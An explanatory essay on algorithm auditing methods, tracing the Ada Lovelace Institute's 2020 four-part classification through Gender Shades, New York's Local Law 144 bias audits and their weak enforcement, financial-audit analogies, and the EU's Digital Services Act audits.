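# The Ada Lovelace Institute's "Examining the Black Box" and the use of audit methods from other fields on algorithms

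## What did the 2020 report say, and where did its four methods come from?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box*, published in April 2020, is a short guide to ways to check algorithms that make or inform decisions, from content moderation to criminal sentencing. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up the London research institute in 2018 and funds it. The institute wrote the report with DataKind UK, a charity that brings volunteer data scientists to other charities, and with support from the Open Society Foundations. The report was mainly for policymakers, who had spent several years calling for "algorithm audits" and "algorithmic impact assessments" without agreeing on what either phrase meant.

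In 2016 the Obama White House called for research on algorithmic auditing, and the mathematician Cathy O'Neil called for audits in her book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was developing an "auditing framework" for AI. AI Now, an American research institute, had proposed impact assessments for public agencies, and Canada's government had adopted its own version. In these years, a computer scientist who heard "audit" was likely to think of an experiment, while a compliance officer was likely to think of something like an inspection of a company's books.

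To sort this out, the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK reviewed research and policy documents and talked to experts from several disciplines. They classified other people's work and tested no methods themselves. They do not say how many experts they consulted or how they chose the literature. Some of the people they thank had written about the practices under review. Reuben Binns had co-written an overview of the Information Commissioner's framework, and Swee Leng Harris had written a paper on data protection impact assessments. The endnotes cite both works. "Examining the Black Box" identifies four practices behind the two popular terms, each derived from an older field.

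| | Bias audit | Regulatory inspection | Algorithmic risk assessment | Algorithmic impact evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A suspected bias in a system's results | A whole system's compliance with law or norms | Effects the system could have on society | Effects the system has on the people subject to it |
| When | After the system is in use | After the system is in use, possibly on a continuing basis | Before use, possibly continuing afterwards | After the system is in use |
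| Who does it | Researchers, investigative journalists, data scientists | Regulators, auditing and compliance professionals | The system's creators or the body commissioning it | Researchers, policymakers |
| Field of origin | Social-science audit studies | Regulatory auditing, such as financial audits | Environmental and data protection impact assessments | Policy impact assessments, usually after the fact |
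| Case study | Gender Shades, a test of commercial face-analysis software | The UK Information Commissioner's draft guidance on auditing AI | Canada's impact assessment questionnaire for government systems | A Stanford evaluation of a child-welfare risk score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania |
| Maturity in 2020 | More established for algorithms, but limited in scope | Emerging; regulators short of skills and capacity, tech firms' compliance teams further along | Established in other fields, new to algorithms; needs evidence that it applies | Established method, new to algorithms; needs evidence that it applies |

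### Two kinds of audit

The bias audit comes from the audit study, a social science field experiment on discrimination. The researcher sends employers identical job applications under different names and compares the replies. Since only the name varies, a difference in the replies suggests that employers are responding to the gender or ethnicity they infer from it. Computer scientists adapted this method to algorithms. They feed chosen inputs into a system and compare the outputs across groups, generally without looking at the code. Testing a system only through its inputs and outputs is called black-box testing.

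Auditors can collect those outputs from a website in several ways. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK took their list of methods from work that Christian Sandvig and colleagues published in 2014. In a scraping audit, a researcher writes a program that sends a site many requests. In a sock-puppet audit, she opens fake accounts and watches what each one receives. She can also recruit real users, as the Who Targets Me project does with volunteers whose browsers record the political adverts they see. Scraping can breach a site's terms of service, and American researchers had long worried that such a breach was a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2020, a US federal court ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that it was not.

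All these designs need a concrete hypothesis. The auditor picks a trait, such as race or age, and a measure, and learns little about anything else. There are few benchmarks for how much difference counts as bias, and the categories are contestable and vary between countries. *Understanding the impact of algorithms*, DataKind UK's summary for charities and data professionals, compares bias audits to home Covid tests because both are good at detecting a problem but much weaker at ruling one out.

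The word "audit" usually means something much broader, which the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK preferred to call "regulatory inspection". An inspector tries to check an entire system against a body of rules, such as data protection or equality law. She may read documentation and code, demand data about users, talk to developers, and watch how staff work with the system. She may also use a bias audit. An outsider can do little of this without the owner's cooperation or a legal power to compel it, so regulators and professionals working with the developers carry out these inspections. The two organisations also doubted that one standard procedure could suit every inspection, because inspecting high-frequency trading has so little in common with inspecting content moderation.

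Confusing the two kinds of audit matters most when someone reads the result. A clean financial audit supports the broad claim that a company's statements are free from material fraud or error, while a clean bias audit supports only a narrow claim, such as that one test found no difference by gender. A legislator who requires an "audit" with a financial audit in mind can easily end up with a bias audit.

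### Impact before and after

The phrase "algorithmic impact assessment" is odd because it refers to the impacts of an algorithm, whereas "environmental impact assessment" refers to impacts on the environment. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK noted this in an endnote but kept the phrase because it was already widely used. They then divided these assessments by when they take place.

The people who build or buy a system carry out an algorithmic risk assessment before it is used. They ask what effects it could have, on whom, and what they could change to prevent harm. As insiders, they can examine details that no outside auditor would see. The method comes from environmental regulation and data protection law, where statutes often require such assessments, but the algorithmic version is meant to cover wider effects on society as well as privacy. The report's summary table gives Canada's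 questionnaire as an example. Its text gives a longer example, RAMSES, a project in which eleven European research and policing institutions built software to trace malware and the payments victims make. One partner, Trilateral Research, assessed the privacy and ethical risks during development and proposed ways to reduce them.

Algorithmic impact evaluation takes place after a system is introduced, and works like an economist's study of a new policy. The researcher compares what happened to people before and after the change. This requires records from the earlier period, which the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK thought might be hard to find for private companies' systems. It also often requires some data from the system's owner.

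The boundary between assessments before and after use is less clear than it looks in the table. The report lists human rights assessments among the precursors of risk assessment, but a few pages later describes them as typically done after the fact. AI Now wanted its assessments to continue after a system went live. Timing is still a sensible way to divide the methods, because an assessment before use is a forecast, and only a later measurement can show whether it was accurate. Neither obliges anyone to act on the findings. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK pointed to Facebook, which commissioned a human rights assessment of its effects in Myanmar and then took actions that contradicted the recommendations.

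### Systems, assurance and parties

All four methods examine algorithmic systems, which include more than code. *Algorithms* (2021), by the UK's competition and consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), defines an algorithmic system as the algorithm, its data, models, processes and objectives, and how people interact with it and use it. Under this definition, the system includes a benefits officer who may overrule a score and the office rule on when she may do so.

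British officials have since grouped the four methods, with several others, under the term "assurance". The term comes from accountancy, and the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it, for AI, as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. This approach built on *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body. CDEI complained of the same double use of "audit" that the 2020 report had described, and also traced the two meanings to the auditing of financial statements and to research on discrimination.

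The CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) separates compliance assurance, which compares a system with an existing standard, from risk assurance, which involves an open-ended question about how the system works. Compliance audits, the closest thing on the CDEI's list to inspection, are a form of compliance assurance, while bias audits, impact assessments and impact evaluations are forms of risk assurance. The distinction helps explain inspection because it shows that an inspector needs an agreed standard to check against. The CDEI thought the lack of such standards was the main barrier. The distinction fits bias audits less well. The CDEI described risk assurance as open-ended and independence as optional for it, but a bias audit starts from one fixed hypothesis, and in 2020 it was usually done by an outsider.

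Assessors also differ in their relationship to the company. A first-party assessment is one that a company makes of its own system. A second-party assessor works under a contract with the company, and a third-party assessor has no contract with it. Many writers use "third party" more loosely. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK wrote of a developer "commissioning a third party", and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses the term for firms that sell their services to the companies they check. Under the strict definition, both are second-party. The distinction is worth keeping because a hired assessor tends to see more of the system than an outsider can, but is less free to embarrass the company.

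### Not "ready to roll out"

In the table's maturity row, the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK called bias audits "more established" because of the varied and growing literature of published audits. The label describes how much auditing had been done and leaves open whether audits make systems fairer. Overall, they concluded that many of the approaches were not "ready to roll out", and they expected this to disappoint policymakers. Regulators had few inspections to learn from. Nobody had published a case study of Canada's questionnaire in use, though the directive behind it had only come into force the month the report was published.

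"Examining the Black Box" recommends further work to address these gaps. Regulators should identify which skills and legal powers they lack, such as the power to compel disclosure or to require systems that an auditor can examine. They should also share failures as well as successes with one another. Public bodies and companies should give independent researchers access and publish case studies of risk assessments that record how the process changed the design. Public bodies should also publish more evaluations done after systems are in use. Civil society groups should keep publishing bias audits, including the methods, and examine whether their audits led to any change.

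*Examining the Black Box* highlights two practical problems with bias audits. Most auditors test a system only once or twice, but its owner keeps updating it and its data keep changing, so the results can become outdated. The outsiders who conduct most of these audits also depend on external funding, which can influence what they study.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK asked researchers to find out whether these methods are useful for governing algorithms and, if so, how to design them. They could point to very little such research, chiefly a follow-up to Gender Shades. To their credit, they acknowledged this openly, though it was slightly awkward in a guide to the four methods.

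The Ada Lovelace Institute took up the regulators' questions itself in a programme of workshops on powers, skills and the sharing of lessons, described in its *Regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems*. The first workshop, in August 2020, used Covid-19 misinformation as its test case. The organisers repeated in the resulting briefing, *Inspecting algorithms in social media platforms* (2020), that no methodology for a regulatory inspection yet existed.

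### Who took up the terms

The Ada Lovelace Institute lists the report's effects on a web page also titled *Examining the black box*. The list has three policy entries, some better supported than others.

The firmest evidence of the report's uptake is the CMA paper of January 2021, which cites it three times. The first citation credits the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK by name for the term "bias audit". The second is for the "comprehensive regulatory inspection" that becomes possible with access to data or code. The third is for risk assessments and impact evaluations, both of which the paper lists among the things the CMA might order a firm to carry out and publish. The CMA, a regulator with investigative powers, was therefore using all four categories nine months after the report was published.

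The second entry is a letter to three members of the European Commission, dated 16 June 2020, from the European Partnership for Democracy and twelve other organisations (EPD, 2020). They asked for a regulator able to interview the people who build platforms' algorithms, examine the training data and impose penalties. The institute correctly describes this as a call for regulatory inspection. But the signatories cite the 2020 report only in a footnote on human rights impact assessment, where it follows a Council of Europe recommendation, so the letter is weak evidence that the report shaped the demand for inspection.

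The last claim is that the report led five British organisations, among them the think tank Demos and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), to write "inspection" where they might have written "audit". Their briefing, ISD's *Algorithm Inspection and Regulatory Access* (2020), does use the word in its title, but the report had little time to influence it. ISD dates the briefing to 29 April 2020. The report's endnotes list web pages accessed on 23 April, and SCL's *Ada Lovelace Institute report* (2020), a news item on the release, appeared on 30 April. Any influence probably came through drafts or conversation, and the only evidence for it is the institute's own claim.

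Terms similar to all four also appear in DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a catalogue from the UK's science and technology ministry. The catalogue lists "regulatory inspection" as a type of compliance audit. DSIT does not credit the 2020 report, and both may have drawn on the same literature.

The vocabulary remained unsettled outside these documents. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) found no single standard process for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, and no common vocabulary for it. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, still found people using "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably.

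## Do bias audits work when a law requires them?

In 2020, outsiders did most bias audits and chose their own targets. New York City then became the first place to require companies to commission audits, in this case of their hiring software. The results have been poor. Few employers have published an audit, and the published ones often lack data that could change their findings. A poorly drafted law and weak enforcement explain much of this, but bias audits also have limits that a better law would not remove.

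### Testing from outside

In the well-known audit study *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, assigning the names at random. Résumés with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

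Fake accounts come closest to this design online because the researcher controls how they differ. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta simulated users who differed only in the gender on their Google ad profile, and had them browse job sites. Google showed adverts for a service coaching people for highly paid jobs 1,852 times to the "men" and 318 times to the "women". The researchers could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or competition from other advertisers was responsible, which is a common limitation of black-box tests.

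The other techniques give the auditor less of this control. A scraper collects far more data, but a site may treat a program differently from a person. Recruited volunteers show the auditor what real people receive, but the men and women among them differ in more than gender.

### Gender Shades and the re-test

*Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known bias audit of an algorithm. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by skin type and gender. They ran the photographs through commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. Because they knew the right answer for every face, they could compare error rates without the matched pairs that Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés effectively provided.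 No program misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified more than a third of the darker-skinned women.

In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the companies' updated programs and through the programs of two companies the original audit had left out. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Re-test, August 2018 |
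|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not in the first audit | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not in the first audit | 22.5% |

Naming several companies at once may have helped. A company that does badly in an audit of its product alone can dismiss the test, but this is harder when customers can see that a rival did better on the same photographs. Amazon and Kairos had faced no such comparison, and their error rates in 2018 were similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

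This evidence is encouraging but thin. It at least measures what happened after an audit, but it covers only five companies, and the ones named were not chosen at random. The re-test also used the same photographs, so the companies may have improved more on these portraits than on faces in general.

### What New York requires

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law covers software that helps employers screen candidates for hiring or promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using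 the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor compares how candidates fare by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. She may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. She counts as independent if she does not work for the employer or the vendor, did not help build, distribute or use the tool, and has no significant financial interest in either company. The department does not approve auditors. Since the employer or vendor hires her, she is a second-party assessor, although most people who write about the law call her a third party.

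Local Law 144 uses the term "bias audit" but changes most of the design. Buolamwini and Gebru chose which systems to test and which images to use. Under the law, the audited side commissions the audit, and the data normally come from the employer's or vendor's records of the tool's past use. The auditor counts outcomes for real applicants rather than sending in matched ones, so the people compared may differ in their qualifications as well as in sex or race.

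The law also sets no pass mark. The department tells employers that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds, though discrimination law still applies. The hope was that publicity would lead job seekers to avoid biased tools and employers to press vendors for better ones.

### How an impact ratio works, and what missing data do to it

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example of the required calculation. In it, 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio is each group's rate divided by the most selected group's rate, which gives 1.0 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women.

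That is exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule, which federal guidelines introduced in 1978. Under the rule, agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. It has always been a rule of thumb rather than the legal definition of discrimination, and Local Law 144 does not mention it. Employers still have a reason to monitor their ratios, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone who sues them.

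Suppose 20 more applicants did not state their sex. The law lets the auditor leave them out of the calculation if the summary gives their number. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, or 0.33, and their impact ratio would be 0.67. If the tool instead advanced them all, the rate would be 60 out of 120, or 0.5, and the ratio would be 1.0. The published ratio of 0.8 is therefore compatible both with equal selection rates and with a ratio well below the line.

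Gerchick and colleagues put this into a general formula. If *n* known members of a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, then:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Dividing both ends by the rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio. The formula assumes that every unknown applicant belongs to one group and that the other groups' rates stay fixed. This is unlikely to be true, and Gerchick and colleagues offer the bounds as an illustration. An auditor could narrow the bounds by reporting how many unknown applicants advanced, but the law does not require this.

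When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Few employers use the median as their cutoff. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 15 are men and 5 are women. The audit reports an impact ratio of 1.0 for women, while the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

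### Why so few employers published anything

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 Cornell students to look for the required documents as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The search and a follow-up survey of the employers turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

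An outsider cannot tell which of the roughly 95% of employers without a visible report were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not cover it, or might not know about the law. It might still be looking for an auditor, or might have had an audit done and kept the result private. It might also have posted the report where nobody will find it, or sent its notices by email. Some of these are violations and others are legal. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

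The main cause is the definition of a covered tool. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. Coverage therefore depends on how recruiters use a score, so two employers can use identical software and only one may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. Of 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

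Employers also have a financial reason not to publish unfavourable audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a discrimination suit could cost much more, and such an audit would be useful evidence in one. One employer in their pilot search had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in the city.

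Other evidence suggests that the published audits are a flattering sample. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. But people in the audit business, who had seen unpublished results, told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues in interviews for *Auditing Work* (2024) that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it, though the interviews cannot establish how common this is.

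### What the published audits contain

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and experts in the second half of 2023. The researchers were not neutral, since some had commented on the city's draft rules and two worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute. Most of the auditors interviewed liked the law's aim but thought the law worked badly. One called it "the first pancake", which is usually awful but necessary for the later ones.

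The auditors' biggest practical problem was getting data. The law puts duties on employers, but vendors often hold the records and have no obligation to hand them over. Auditors who do get data have a lot of freedom in how they use it. One said someone acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows that gave "stellar results". The city forbids auditors to guess applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said some auditors guessed from names anyway. One client with no data on gender had assumed an even split because the national population is roughly evenly split.

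Auditors also disagreed about whether they could advise a client on fixing a tool and still count as independent when they audited it. A few employers had assigned the audit to another department of their own company, which the city's guidance does not allow.

The most complete study of the audits themselves is by Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Employers had sometimes replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by one from 2024.

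In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several, these applicants outnumbered those with known details. Where an audit disclosed the number of applicants with missing data, Gerchick and colleagues used their formula to calculate what share of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The share was 70% if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, and 28% if they had the same demographic mix as the known applicants. These percentages don't estimate how many ratios actually were below 0.8.

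As published, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This does not contradict the nine out of 386 that Wright and colleagues found, because the two figures cover different sets of audits and count different things. A report that covers sex, race and their combinations can easily contain thirty ratios, and one ratio below 0.8 is enough to put an audit in the 53%. Small groups can also fall below 0.8 by chance, because the four-fifths rule takes no account of sample size. None of the low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone.

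The data behind the ratios sometimes had little connection to the employer. The city lets employers pool their records with those of other employers using the same tool, even for different kinds of jobs. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share some results. Where records are too scarce, an auditor may use "test data", for which the city sets no requirements. About 16% of the reports used it. In at least one, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. Random scores will show hardly any difference between large groups, however biased the tool is.

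Vendors nonetheless advertised the results. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. All 32 companies had published something, so these reviews provided no information about employers that had published nothing.

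Complaints were supposed to identify those employers. But DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline would depend on applicants noticing that a tool had scored them and that an audit was missing.

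Wright and colleagues thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. But according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the department had this power and rarely used it. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which audits hiring tools under this law and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The firm therefore has a stake in how strictly the city enforces the law.

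The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check each year whether employers have renewed their audits, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to look into why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals probably matter more than the promises, because outsiders can see so little.

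The department has had a new commissioner since early 2026, Samuel Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, reports that he has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The alert names algorithmic decision-making as one of his early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) says his AI strategy is to enforce existing laws. Local Law 144 is one of them, but the department divides its attention between that law and pricing, subscriptions and customer-service chatbots.

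### The law's faults and the method's

A city council could fix many of these problems. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any tool that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit in a public archive, in a standard format, before using a tool. A new law could also ban made-up scores and require vendors to supply data. Because the interviewees disagreed about independence, auditors might need to be licensed, as states license accountants.

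Whether to set a pass mark is a harder choice. An employer can publish a terrible ratio and keep using the tool if there is no pass mark, but setting one would give auditors and their clients a stronger motive to choose favourable data. The rules on data would therefore have to come first.

New York's audits also lack the competitive pressure that may have helped Gender Shades. Buolamwini and Gebru gave three rivals the same test, but the city's audits use different applicants, jobs and cut-offs, so nobody can rank the vendors. A few signs suggest that the law changed behaviour anyway. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in the city, and some auditors said that clients had begun to document their systems properly. Nobody knows whether hiring became fairer, because no one has comparable figures over time.

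Even a well-drafted law would not remove the limits of the method. An audit for race and sex bias leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, each of which would need its own data and comparison. An audit of one tool does not cover what recruiters and other tools do before and after it. Impact ratios also do not measure whether a tool picks people who are good at the job.

The ratio does not show whether the tool treats equally qualified people alike. If the women who apply are better qualified than the men, a tool that marks women down can still produce a ratio of 1.0. An auditor with access to the tool could detect this with a test in the style of Bertrand and Mullainathan, submitting the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's name and comparing the scores. She would also have no missing demographic data, because she would have assigned the names herself.

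But that test also misses some bias. A tool that penalises career breaks would give both versions of the résumé the same score and pass, while rejecting more women in practice. The impact ratio would detect this. To catch both kinds of bias, a law would have to require both tests and repeat them for every protected group.

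## Can algorithms be inspected as company accounts are?

A law that required both tests would still cover only bias. A regulator may also need to know whether a platform protects children's data or acts on complaints. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK called this broader check "regulatory inspection" and traced it to financial auditing. Since 2024, the largest online platforms in the EU have had to publish the results of a similar check every year. Their auditors have found many breaches but have mostly avoided judging the algorithms themselves.

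### How a financial audit works

Suppose a furniture maker reports that it had £5 million in the bank on 31 December. The claim covers one company on one date, and accounting standards define what counts as cash, so the directors and the auditor mean the same thing by the word. The auditor writes to the bank to confirm the balance. She may also count some of the stock and redo some of the company's calculations. She decides in advance how large an error would matter to an investor and concentrates on errors that large.

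She then gives one of four opinions: the accounts are fair, they are fair apart from a stated problem, they are not fair, or she could not get enough evidence to judge. Accountants call the last a disclaimer of opinion. A clean opinion gives "reasonable assurance", meaning she is confident enough to state that the accounts are free from serious error but does not guarantee it. A cheaper review gives "limited assurance", meaning she states only that she found no sign of serious error.

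A financial auditor needs a licence and may not own shares in the company she audits. A public body, such as the UK's Financial Reporting Council, inspects audit firms' work and can fine them. But the company pays the auditor, so even she is a second-party assessor.

The system for auditing company accounts took a long time to build. It began in 1844, when the British Parliament made company directors give investors audited accounts, as Mökander (2023) recounts in *Auditing of AI*. It still fails, as when the accountancy firm EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist.

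The accounting scholar Michael Power made a more general criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997), where he called auditing a "ritual of verification" whose main product is comfort. Mökander largely accepts this description but thinks the ritual can be useful. If auditors follow a regular and open procedure, people with competing interests have some reason to trust one another, even though the audit cannot remove every risk. This is a reasonable reply as long as the procedure sometimes produces bad news, because an audit that everyone passes gives people no reason for the comfort it provides.

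### A financial audit for a hiring tool

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) make the most detailed attempt to apply these parts to algorithms. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, they propose a "criterion audit". They all worked for BABL AI, a company that sells such audits, and had used the method under New York's Local Law 144.

| Part | Company accounts | Criterion audit of a hiring tool |
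|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Accounting standards | A public list of conditions based on the law |
| Subject | One company's statements for one year | One tool, with its data and the staff responsible for it |
| Evidence | Records, letters from banks, recalculations | The company's own tests and documents, which the auditor verifies |
| Result | One of four opinions, with a level of assurance | A result for each condition and an overall opinion, with a level of assurance |
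| Auditor | Licensed | Should have accredited training, but little exists |
| Oversight | A public body inspects audit firms | No equivalent yet |

The auditor first finds out how the tool works and who runs it. The company sends her documents, and she makes a provisional judgement on each condition. She then checks whether the documents are accurate, for example by watching staff rerun the bias calculation. She publishes a report, and the company gets a certificate showing whether the tool passed.

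In this version, the company does the testing and the auditor checks it. Lam and colleagues argue that an auditor who ran the tests herself would be judging her own work. Checking is also cheaper for a company with hundreds of algorithms. But the company then decides what to test, and Lam and colleagues accept that direct testing may better protect against rubber-stamping.

Their conditions for New York go beyond the law. The company must have someone responsible for bias who has the power to change the product, and must have assessed the tool's risks. These requirements can improve how the impact ratio is calculated. If recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, for instance, the auditor should ask whether the ratio takes page position into account. But the main conditions set no minimum ratio, because the law sets none. A company could apparently pass with a very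 low ratio if it had calculated and disclosed it properly.

The lack of agreed standards is the most obvious difficulty. Experts still disagree about how to define fairness mathematically, and few companies use the auditing criteria that standards bodies have published. This lets auditors compete by being lenient. A rival could drop BABL AI's extra conditions, charge less and still satisfy New York's law. Accountants call a company's search for a more lenient auditor "opinion shopping", and Lam and colleagues found little to prevent it in AI auditing.

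Algorithms can also change after an audit, while last year's sales stay the same. A platform may retrain its recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees, the day after an auditor inspects it. The auditor can instead examine the company's procedure for testing changes, which is more likely to stay the same. But she learns less about what users receive this way, since a company can follow a careful procedure and still build a harmful system.

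The effects of an algorithm depend on its context too. A hiring score does little harm if recruiters ignore it and a lot if they reject everyone below a cutoff. Accounts also require judgement, for example in estimating how much a company will lose on unpaid loans. But accountants have had well over a century to agree on how to make such judgements and who is qualified to make them.

### What legal powers add

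A regulator can demand evidence that a company would not give an outsider. *Examining the Black Box* (2020) uses the UK Information Commissioner's draft framework as its example of inspection. The Commissioner's office put the draft out for consultation in February 2020 and published the final version that July as *Guidance on AI and data protection*. The guidance advised organisations on how to comply with data protection law and gave the office's auditors a basis for their checks.

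The office later audited companies that make AI recruitment tools, with their consent, and published its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names. Calculating an impact ratio would not have revealed either practice. The office made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. This is probably the best British example of a regulatory inspection working as envisioned in the 2020 report, though the office mainly checked compliance with data protection law.

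The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) describes six inspection methods, including scraping and fake accounts, and sets out what a regulator could add to testing from outside. Legal powers help most with the two methods that depend on the company's cooperation. A regulator could order a platform to hand over its code or to build an interface that supplies the data the regulator wants. Code can show what a system is designed to maximise, but it reveals little about the effects on users, and even a platform's own engineers rarely understand all of it.

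The institute wanted regulators to have access to a company's policies, processes and outcomes. For hate speech, an inspector would read the platform's definition, interview the staff who apply it, and measure how much hate speech users still see. A platform could have an excellent definition that its moderators have no time to apply, and an inspector who only read the documents would miss this. The institute also wanted regulators to be able to penalise platforms that obstruct independent researchers.

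The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 gave the communications regulator, Ofcom, some of these powers. As Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) explain in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Ofcom can inspect a company itself or order a report from a "skilled person" whom it appoints or approves. That gives the company less control over who assesses it. But Ofcom expected to keep these powers for more serious cases, so they are not a routine audit.

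### The EU's yearly audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) made such audits routine. It places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 37 requires each company to hire an independent auditor every year at its own expense. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, from handling users' complaints to assessing "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises.

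For each duty, the auditor gives a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion, with reasonable assurance. If she finds deficiencies, the platform must respond in a published implementation report. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) describes this step as part of the Act's enforcement.

*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) sets out the rules on auditor independence under the Digital Services Act (DSA). An auditor must not have sold the platform non-audit services in the previous year, work for it for more than ten years in a row, or charge a fee that depends on the result. But the firm that audits a platform's accounts may also do its DSA audit. Terzis and colleagues doubted that such a firm would readily publish a negative report on a valuable client.

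The first 19 audits came out in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a start-up, audited Wikipedia.

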